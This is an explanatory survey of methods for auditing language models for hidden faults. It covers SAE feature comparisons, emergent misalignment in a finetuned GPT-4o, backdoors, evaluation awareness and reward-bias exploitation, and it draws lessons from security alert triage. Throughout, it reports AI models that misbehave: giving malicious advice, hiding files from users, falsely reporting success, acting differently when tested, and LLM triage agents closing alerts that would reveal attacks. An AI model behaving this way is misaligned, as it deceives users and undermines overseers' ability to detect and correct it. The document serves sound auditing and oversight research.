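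Jiang, Sun and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to texts in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method needs no access to the model that wrote the texts. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and Goodfire's SAE records which features fire. The comparison has five steps:

1. For each feature, keep the highest activation anywhere in the document. The document becomes a list of 65,536 numbers, most of them with a description attached.
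2. Calculate the share of documents in each collection in which the feature fires.
3. Subtract the baseline's share from the target's. If there are several baselines, subtract the highest of their shares.
4. Take up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below three percentage points, and write new descriptions for them.
5. Have a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses, and have a judge check each hypothesis against every response.

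The three-point threshold keeps the list short but excludes rare behaviour. In the example above, the grader pattern would barely qualify and the hidden file would not.

The researchers first tested the method on two collections of text with known differences. One contained film descriptions labelled by genre. For the other, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in 13 tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known label, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. For the "casual" tone, the top feature was about slang and informal speech. For the "organized" tone, it was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material, which an auditor might not have connected with tone.

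They then compared models whose differences nobody had labelled.

| Target and baseline | Differences found |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine other leading models | Invites further interaction (+46 points), clarifies ambiguities (+20) |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, the model it was finetuned from | Stray words such as "nobody" or "everybody" (+8.6), sarcasm (+5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a message about being evaluated | Structured thinking (+19), formal definitions in an academic tone (+18) |

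An auditor would be unlikely to search for a fault like these stray words. In one response, LLaVA-Next politely refused to talk dirty and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker".

For comparison, the researchers built two methods that use only a language model, which reads responses to the same prompt, lists their differences, and then summarizes or clusters the lists. The SAE method's hypotheses had larger verified differences on average, and the alternatives cost two to eight times as much. This measure favors the SAE method, which selects features by their difference in frequency. The language model tended to propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning, which an auditor may also want to know about. The SAE method has a clearer cost advantage when an auditor compares many models, because it needs to process each response only once.

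### Patterns that occur together

The same lists can reveal pairs of properties that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues used normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[*p*(*i*, *j*) ÷ (*p*(*i*) × *p*(*j*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*i*, *j*)

Here *p*(*i*) and *p*(*j*) are the shares of documents with each feature, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both. A score of 0 means the features are independent, and 1 means they always occur together. If two features each appear in 1% of documents and both appear in 0.8%, the score is about 0.91. Most high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common.

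To test this, they hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and others gave conservative economic opinions in academic language. The SAE method recovered the planted links. A language model that read the same collection found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the documents.

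They also examined 10,000 examples from the data used to finetune Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts were correlated with a "hope" feature in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model method had missed this correlation. The researchers wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase, especially for questions with several parts and a named character. It even used the phrase for some coding questions, whereas Meta's own finetuned version of the same base model never did. The fault is harmless, but the researchers found it without suspecting it beforehand, traced it to the training data and confirmed it in the model's behaviour.

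### How SAE features compare with ordinary embeddings

The individual numbers in ordinary (dense) embeddings have no labels, and clustering by them tends to group texts by subject. On 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, dense embeddings produced groups about money, time and counting objects. When Jiang and colleagues kept only SAE features related to step-by-step reasoning, they got groups of solutions that used "first" and "then", that used "so" and "since", and that went straight to the calculation.

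To check the groups, a language model assigned each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. It put 55% to 75% of solutions back in their original SAE cluster, compared with 42% to 98% for the dense clusters. The SAE clusters were so no more distinct, but they showed a kind of variation that the dense clusters did not. In a test on 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, the SAE method recovered each kind of variation more precisely than the other methods tested.

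The researchers also tested searches for properties that a text shows but doesn't mention. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a document about loops, while the SAE method returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, the SAE method matched or beat the alternatives. It did best on chat responses and similar material, which resemble the data used to train the SAE.

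The method costs more than dense embeddings and can miss concepts that the SAE's dictionary lacks. It also only describes what Llama represents while reading a response. If another model represented the prompt as a likely test but wrote an ordinary answer, the text might show no sign of this, and the auditor would have to examine that model's own activations.

### Ranking features by change after finetuning

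*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) made such a comparison inside GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues had found that finetuning this model on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by finetuning it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

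They looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They ran the original and finetuned models on 44 questions that tend to provoke bad answers, and calculated each feature's average activation in both models.
2. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had risen and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and graded its answers. They then adjusted the steering strength for the most promising ones so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

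Steering against these ten features also reduced misalignment in the finetuned models. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. It perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others the researchers examined. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

The features' positions in the ranking show why the third step was necessary. The toxic persona feature was number 10, and none of the features that had risen more made the final list. The other nine on that list were numbers 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so an auditor who tested only the top 100 would have found four of the ten. Reading descriptions would not have been enough either. Only steering linked misalignment to number 401, described as "mixed-genre textual corpus", and number 573, which concerned reflective first-person prose.

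This procedure used questions already known to reveal the problem, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without them, measuring activations on the finetuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. At ten seconds per description, an auditor could skim all 100 in about 17 minutes. This result is encouraging for finding unknown problems, but the researchers did not show how to do the steering step when nobody knows which behaviour to grade.

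A known feature can also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. The behaviour was known and simple to grade, and the finetuning was brief and narrow, so features related to misalignment were likely to be among the largest changes. Long and varied training would change many more features for harmless reasons, and could create concepts that an SAE trained beforehand doesn't contain. For such cases the researchers suggest crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary from both models together.

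Later work refines the ranking. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a contrast that cancels shifts caused only by training on a particular subject. An auditor can do something similar by comparing a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on good medical advice, since features for medicine should rise in both. The paper also gives priority to features that rank highly for several subjects. Its final selection relies on descriptions, however, so it could drop a feature with a bland description, like number 401. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) includes features that finetuning weakened as well as those it strengthened, and measures its results on different prompts from those used to find the features.

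### When the largest changes aren't the causes

A feature can change a great deal without causing the behaviour that worries the auditor. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by their estimated effect. They used a single model that sometimes gave a bad answer and sometimes a good one to the same prompt, and calculated each feature's attribution to both answers:

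*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

In this formula, *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation at a token of the prompt and *ā* is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. The attribution is therefore high if the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one.

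Suppose one feature is 10 units above its average and has a gradient of −0.01, while another is 3 units above and has a gradient of −0.2. The first is further from its average, but its attribution is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the second.

With 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. The same was true with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. One feature ranked first by attribution and had the strongest steering effect in both experiments. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long political arguments, but steering with it made answers aggressive and inflammatory. An auditor who read only the description of those texts might have dismissed it as a politics feature.

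Attribution requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it helps to explain a problem that someone has already noticed. Ranking by change in activation needs two closely related models but no examples, so it is more useful for finding unknown problems. An auditor can use the ranking to find a suspicious behaviour, collect examples of it and then use attribution to look for the cause.

### Comparing each neuron with its earlier self

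Comparing neurons does not require a dictionary. Ordinary finetuning changes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without adding or reordering its neurons, so each neuron in the finetuned model has an exact counterpart in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compared these counterparts in the second part of their November 2026 study. The models they examined had three kinds of trained fault: backdoors, emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They used the comparison to find the neurons behind each behaviour and to build auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the weights.

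Working from the weights is especially useful for finding backdoors. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, so comparing activations on ordinary prompts may show nothing, but the change that created the backdoor is always present in the weights.

Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. This suggests that a catalogue written for the base model could remain partly useful for the finetuned one. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's activations at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A changed neuron may therefore be easier to interpret by what it adds than by everything that activates it.

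They then compared neurons in models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who compared only the models' test scores would miss this difference, because accuracy falls in both cases.

### Evaluation awareness against a baseline

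Auditors can apply the same logic to NLA descriptions. The best-documented case is the measurement of unspoken evaluation awareness by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Their any-of-50 rule gave a floor of 4% on ordinary coding sessions and rates above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations.

The 16 tests were seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. The researchers compared them with the coding sessions, randomly chosen user traffic, and traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The flagged traffic is the most demanding baseline because it resembles many safety tests, so a measure that only responded to dark subject matter would produce high rates there too. The rates on real traffic were low, though above zero.

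In a more closely matched experiment, Claude rewrote the user prompts from 11 evaluations to look like real requests and left the system prompts unchanged. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

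The 5% line is a weak test for any single evaluation because the floor came from only 2 flagged transcripts out of 50. If an evaluation also had 50 transcripts, three flags would put it above 5%, but the difference between three flags and two gives a *z* of only 0.4. A *z* of 2 would require nine flags, or 18%. The evidence is stronger when the auditor considers the evaluations together with the steering and rewriting experiments.

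Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. This would be much easier, but the model could work out the answer from the full transcript even if it hadn't suspected one while responding. It might also answer dishonestly.

### How many tokens to sample

Flagging a transcript on the strength of one description makes the measure sensitive, and it also multiplies errors. If each description has a probability *p* of being flagged, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 50 is flagged is:

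1 − (1 − *p*)^50

| Chance that one description is flagged | At least 1 of 50 | At least 2 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 2% | 63.6% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 72.1% |

For a transcript in which the model suspected nothing, the first column is the error rate. An error rate of one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of innocent transcripts, close to the floor in the coding sessions, and a rate of 1% would flag about 40%. If errors occurred in runs, the same average rate would flag fewer transcripts, because several errors would fall in the same transcript.

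The number of descriptions also has to be the same for every transcript, or long transcripts would look more suspicious than short ones. With an error rate of 0.1% per description, an auditor who described 1,000 tokens of a long transcript would flag it by mistake 63% of the time.

The table also applies to transcripts in which the model did suspect a test. The first column is then the share of tokens whose descriptions would reveal the suspicion. Requiring two flagged descriptions instead of one reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If 1% of the tokens are revealing, the chance of catching the transcript falls from 39.5% to 8.9%.

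The blackmail evaluation shows the problem with a small sample. It was the only evaluation in which the model mentioned its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the NLA measure flagged a smaller share. The responses were several thousand tokens long. If a 4,000-token response contained a 40-token remark about being tested, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss the remark about 60% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 300 tokens to have a 95% chance of including part of it. At 500 tokens per description, this would raise the output for each transcript from 25,000 tokens to about 150,000.

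Spacing the sample evenly takes no extra compute. Sampling every 80th token would catch a 40-token remark half the time and a remark of 80 tokens or more every time. A random sample of the same size would miss an 80-token remark 36% of the time. But better coverage might not have solved the problem here, since even the descriptions of tokens next to the remark showed no sign of awareness. An auditor should therefore also have a language model read the full text of each response, which takes far less compute than describing its activations.

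Some tokens are also more informative than others. In the Claude Haiku 3.5 model trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward model, NLA descriptions mentioned those biases most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A sample of only the response's words would miss that token. An auditor who doesn't know where a problem will appear can generate descriptions at a few such fixed positions in every transcript and at an evenly spaced sample of the other tokens, recording the rate for each separately.

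## What should be read first, and what does security alert triage teach?

Searches and comparisons can reduce ten million descriptions to a few hundred suspicious clusters, but if each cluster takes hours to check, an auditor still can't get through them all. Triage means deciding which clusters to investigate, in what order, and which to set aside. Computer security teams have triaged alerts for decades, and researchers have measured some of the ways it goes wrong.

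### How a security operations centre works

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Software compares activity with detection rules, such as one for repeated password guessing, and raises an alert when they match. First-line analysts read each alert and either close it or escalate it to colleagues to investigate further. Analysts may never look at a closed alert again, so wrongly closing one can let an attack continue.

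Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Over four years, a team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. From 2020, software handled some of these automatically. Only about 0.01% of all alerts were connected with successful attacks. For comparison, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Fuse*, estimate from experience that a team of ten can process about 300 alerts a day.

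Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement when people face too many alerts, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) suggests three measurable signs of it: the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision on, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert or skimming for the highest severity scores, and both habits create blind spots.

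### Why a good filter returns mostly false alarms

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 clusters of descriptions point to real problems, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It returns 9 real clusters and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its results are real. At 20 minutes per cluster, checking every flagged cluster would take about 170 hours, or about 19 hours for each real problem found.

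Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when real events are rare, how far anyone can trust a security alarm depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. The table varies that rate for the 10,000 clusters and keeps the catch rate at 90%.

| Harmless clusters wrongly flagged | Real results | False results | Share of results that are real |
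|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Improving the catch rate helps much less. If the filter in the top row caught all ten real clusters, the share would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

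A second filter as good as the first would reduce the flagged clusters to about 8 real ones and 25 false ones if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. But two language models that read the same descriptions probably make related mistakes, because a description that wrongly mentions deception can mislead both.

### How people respond to false alarms

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he turned to studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Twenty years later, *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that researchers had still published few quantitative experiments on security analysts, although studies of other operators had shown that rare events and frequent false alarms reduce performance. The evidence from security itself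 comes mostly from interviews, workplace studies and individual cases.

The best-known case is the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, in which attackers installed software to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that Target had bought a $1.6 million detection tool months earlier. The tool detected the malicious software and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Security staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have distrusted the alarm. The case is consistent with alert fatigue but doesn't prove it was the cause.

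Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives and that analysts still had to look at them.

Analysts in the interviews used "false positive" to mean two things. In a false alarm, no security event occurred. One interviewee's customer sold a product called a drop table, which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm about a database attack. In a benign trigger, the rule detects what it was written to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. A rule that flags outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that knowingly runs them.

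Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. They recruited participants through senior managers rather than at random, so their figures may not be typical. However, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger count, where 49% of the alerts were benign triggers and at least another 27% were real attacks that failed.

Model auditors face both kinds of error. A description that reports a suspicion the model never had is a false alarm. The two flagged coding sessions about designing evaluations were probably benign triggers. Better descriptions would reduce false alarms but not benign triggers, which an auditor can recognise only by reading the surrounding conversation.

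Analysts' recorded reasons may also be less reliable than their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, but an auditor who receives a list of dismissed clusters should still want the evidence for each dismissal as well as the verdict.

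### Grouping alarms by cause and context

In the early 2000s, the security researcher Klaus Julisch argued that analysts should deal with the causes of alarms instead of handling each one individually, because a few persistent causes produce most alarms. His method replaces specific details with more general ones, such as a computer's address with its network, until many alarms look the same. An analyst then looks for their common cause. For example, updating Java once would stop all the alarms about the outdated version.

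Grouping similar alerts can greatly reduce how much an analyst has to read. In a November 2021 attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an attacker entered a server through a misconfigured database and used the server to scan other computers and guess passwords. The attack produced about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 recorded the same kind of login attempt. An analyst who grouped the alerts by type and source would have had only a handful of items to read.

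Descriptions can share a cause in the same way. If 4,000 descriptions mention a hidden grader, the auditor should first check whether their transcripts contain the same instruction about scoring. If they do, those descriptions count as one observation of how the model responds to that instruction.

DeepCASE, a later system, clusters alerts that have similar sequences of events around them on a device, so an analyst's decision about one cluster can cover many alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list it among the few systems that researchers have tested in the field with analysts involved. DeepCASE's priorities depend on analysts' labels, so a wrong label can affect every alert in the cluster. An auditor who dismisses a cluster of 5,000 descriptions after reading ten takes the same risk.

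Another system, NoDoze, ranks alerts by how unusual the chain of events behind them is. Suppose a rule raises the same alert whenever a program opens a command window. The chain is ordinary if an administrator's maintenance tool opens the window every night, but suspicious if a word processor opens it after loading an email attachment. If one attachment in ten opens in a word processor, and the word processor then opens a command window one time in 1,000, the suspicious chain has a probability of about one in 10,000.

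An auditor could rank transcripts similarly. Descriptions that mention a grader are common, but one that comes between a failed calculation and a false report of success may be very rare. The main weakness of ranking by frequency, as Wu and colleagues point out, is that attackers can use legitimate commands whose statistics look normal. A transcript in which a model misbehaves through a series of ordinary steps would also rank low.

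### Adding up risk

Risk-based alerting collects weak signals about the same computer or user. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but together on one machine within a day they suggest an intrusion. One security team that adopted the method reported that the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Others reported that the number of alerts fell by 80%, or even 800-fold.

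*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of such claims. It scores alerts on five properties and measures how well each score ranks real alerts above false ones in eight datasets. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

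| Ranking by | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of different rules that fired on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Number of alerts on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Severity assigned by the rule's author | 0.72 |
| Irregular timing, over a day | 0.57 |
| Rarity of the alert type, over a day | 0.48 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

The researchers set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, so the combination's result isn't simply due to fitting the weights to the test data. The variety of rules received the most weight, 44% on average, while severity received 12%.

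In the dataset with the smallest share of real alerts (44 out of 9,186), an analyst who read the top 10% of the combined ranking would see 43 of the 44. Ranking by severity would put only about 29 in the top 10%. In another dataset, the combined ranking put 50 of 51 real alerts in the top 10%, compared with about 8 when ranked by severity.

These results make it believable that the amount of reading could fall by 80% or 90%. They don't confirm the 800-fold figure. An 800-fold reduction would leave about 11 of the dataset's 9,186 alerts, fewer than the 44 real ones. A team could reach that figure by bundling many alerts into one notice, but someone would still have to check the alerts inside. Even among the top 10% of alerts, about 919, 95% were false.

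There are other reasons for caution. Only one of the eight datasets contained real business activity, and the attacks in all of them were simulated. No analysts took part, so the study measured the order of the alerts, not analyst fatigue. When the software could use only earlier alerts to score a new one, the combination's AUROC fell to 0.75, but an auditor with a finished collection of transcripts doesn't face that restriction.

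Ranking alerts by rarity worked almost perfectly in the dataset with 44 real alerts. It failed in others because the attack produced thousands of similar alerts, which ranked near the bottom. A search for isolated descriptions misses common faults for the same reason.

For model audits, the natural unit to rank is the transcript. A transcript with descriptions of a suspected test, a hidden file and a false report should rank above one with 50 descriptions of a suspected test. Counting different concerns rather than descriptions also reduces the effect of neighbouring tokens whose descriptions repeat the same mistake.

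The formula for adding up risk can make that problem worse. In a simulation of a large technology company's network, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, updates each entity's risk *r* whenever a new signal of weight *w* arrives:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Three signals with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give a risk of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.71, which is just above Canale's alert threshold of 0.7. But 50 signals with a weight of 0.05 each would give 0.92. If those signals were descriptions of neighbouring tokens that all shared one error, the transcript would look almost certainly dangerous. Canale reduces the weight of rules that fire often, and an auditor could count each concern once per transcript.

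Canale judged methods by the share of attacks they found before producing more than ten false positives a day. Letting risk spread between linked users, devices and programs raised that share from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems. When the network was ten times larger, the share found within the same limit halved. On real login records, which had less information to link, the methods found attackers' activity within the limit only once. An auditor who describes ten times as many transcripts without adding reading time will probably also find a smaller share of the problems.

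### When language models do the triage

A language model can read every alert without getting tired, but it can also close the alerts that would reveal an attack. In Canale's simulation, a model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but for 31% to 44% of the attacks, it closed every alert that would have revealed them. Attackers could make it miss more by writing innocent explanations into fields it would read. Further training by reward made a small model worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks. It closed 36% of alerts about new attack types before this training, and 43% to 86% after it across six runs.

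*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how such mistakes happen. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The model had tools for searching the surrounding records. They tried five common ways of organising its work, and every one missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the model made a few searches and then decided, did best.

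The records of these investigations showed three recurring problems:

- The model treated an empty search as evidence of safety. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.
- Reviewing its own work made the model less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
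- It didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert, although closing ends the investigation. Four of the five methods had found fewer records before dismissals than before escalations.

The researchers then redesigned the process. One agent gathers evidence and makes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search has been thorough enough. This reduced missed attack alerts to 3.1%, while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

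In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught about 93% of attacks, as many as the full system. This suggests that most of the improvement in catching attacks comes from better evidence-gathering, while the later stages mainly reduce false alarms. Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from two kinds of website scanning, so the 3.1% may not hold for other attacks. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, the system caught 95% of the attack alerts.

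Other studies report better results on narrower tasks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of a small set of alerts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 96%. Those models were newer, and Tsegai and colleagues note that the benchmark supplies the relevant network recording with each alert, so the model doesn't have to find it. Claude caught every attack in the set but wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 24,000 harmless alerts a day would get about 1,900 false alarms.

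*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divided alert triage among several specialised agents, which reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2%. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. The main results don't include a separate figure for missed attacks. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a company in this field.

Canale's most useful result for auditors is about limiting the model's authority. A fixed policy sent every alert with a risk of at least 0.9 straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only with high confidence. In three simulated worlds, the complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it had to decide on. In three new worlds, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks whose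 types had played no part in tuning it.

An auditor can adopt the same policy by deciding in advance which clusters a model may not dismiss, such as any that suggest deception or sabotage. To dismiss any other cluster, the model should have to name the transcripts it read and the harmless explanation it found, not just report that it found no further evidence.

### A ranking rule for clusters

An auditor with limited time can rank clusters by what each hour of checking is likely to achieve:

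priority = *p* × *s* ÷ *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the cluster describes something the model really does, *s* is the severity if it does, and *c* is the number of hours needed to check. One way to measure severity is by the number of hours of work that discovering the problem would be worth. A priority above 1 then means the check is, on average, worth the hours it takes.

The base-rate calculation gives a starting point for *p*. If the filter's flag is the only evidence that a cluster points to a serious problem, the chance that the cluster is real is about 1.8%, or odds of 9 to 500. Suppose earlier audits showed that real clusters draw on several transcripts four times as often as false ones. A flagged cluster that draws on several transcripts would then have odds of 36 to 500, or a chance of about 7%.

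The table applies the rule to three patterns from the invented comparison of an old and a new model. The hidden-file pattern appeared in three transcripts, so its chance is 7%. The other values are rough judgements.

| Cluster | Chance real | Severity in hours | Hours to check | Chance × severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing remarks | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A grader will check the output | 0.50 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
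| A file to hide from the user | 0.07 | 100 | 0.5 | 7 | 14 |

The hidden file comes first under the full rule because the auditor can read all three transcripts in half an hour. It would stay first unless its chance of being real were below 1%, so the auditor doesn't need a precise estimate. Ranking by chance alone would put the friendly remarks first, and ranking by chance times severity would put the grader first. Under the full rule, the friendly remarks are not quite worth checking.

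Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use similar reasoning to decide when to escalate an alert. If a missed attack causes a loss of *M* and a false alarm causes a loss of *F*, an analyst should escalate when the chance of an attack is at least *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). When the loss from a miss is ten times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, far below the 50% that many classifiers use. They tested this rule only in simulation. It also requires probabilities that match real frequencies, and a language model's stated confidence of 9% may not mean that nine in 100 such cases are real.

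The ranking rule can postpone time-consuming checks indefinitely, even for severe problems. The auditor can often avoid this by splitting a check into stages, for example by reading ten descriptions with their transcripts and updating *p* and *c* before planning a two-week experiment. The auditor should also rank clusters with a common cause as one item, or they may spend a day confirming the same thing five times. Recording the three estimates separately lets a colleague who disagrees about severity recalculate the order without repeating the work.

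### Where the comparison with security fails

Security operations centers (SOCs) see the same rules fire thousands of times, and they sometimes learn later which alerts were real. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had investigation reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. A team with such records can estimate how often each kind of alert leads to something serious. An auditor of a new model usually has no comparable history, and the next version may behave differently, so the values of *p* in the ranking are much less certain than a security team's could be.

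Even security teams have fewer confirmed outcomes than their alert counts suggest. Only 11 of the 227 attacks fell within the four years of alerts, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of those 11. Better triage would not have found those four, because triage can only reorder what the tools have reported. Similarly, an auditor can't find a model's fault by triaging descriptions that never mention it.

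Security teams can also learn what is normal from periods with little or no hostile activity. For example, Canale's system learns during a 12-hour warm-up which rules fire on harmless events. But an auditor's baseline is often an earlier version of the model, which may have the same faults as the model being audited.

Security alerts also differ from activation descriptions. When a rule reports an outdated version of Java, that version is usually installed, and the analyst has to decide whether it matters. An activation description can be wrong about what the model represented, so an auditor has to check whether it is correct before judging severity.

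Auditors have a major advantage over security teams because they can rerun a prompt, change one detail or steer the model's activations, whereas a security team can't replay an attack on its live network with one condition changed. So auditors can reasonably follow up clusters that are unlikely to be real if a quick experiment could settle whether they are.

### What suppressing a noisy category hides

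The quickest way to shorten a list is to hide a category that is nearly always harmless. Security teams do this by adding exclusions to detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked these exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years.

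Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone added it. One rule detects programs that read the part of Windows memory that can contain passwords. In 2021 a maintainer added an ordinary Windows program to the rule's list of exclusions because it was causing false alarms. Since that revision, the rule has not flagged that program for reading that memory. To remove an exclusion, someone has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies, and usually nobody has that job.

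Maintainers also didn't seem to take more care where the stakes were higher. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that alone covered an attack technique as on rules with backups. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name just by choosing a suitable filename.

Suppression does the most harm when the problem is new. In Canale's simulation, tuning the rules to ignore what was usually harmless reduced detections by two-thirds when new types of attack appeared. An auditor's list of harmless categories has the same weakness, because it reflects the models and faults the auditor has already seen.

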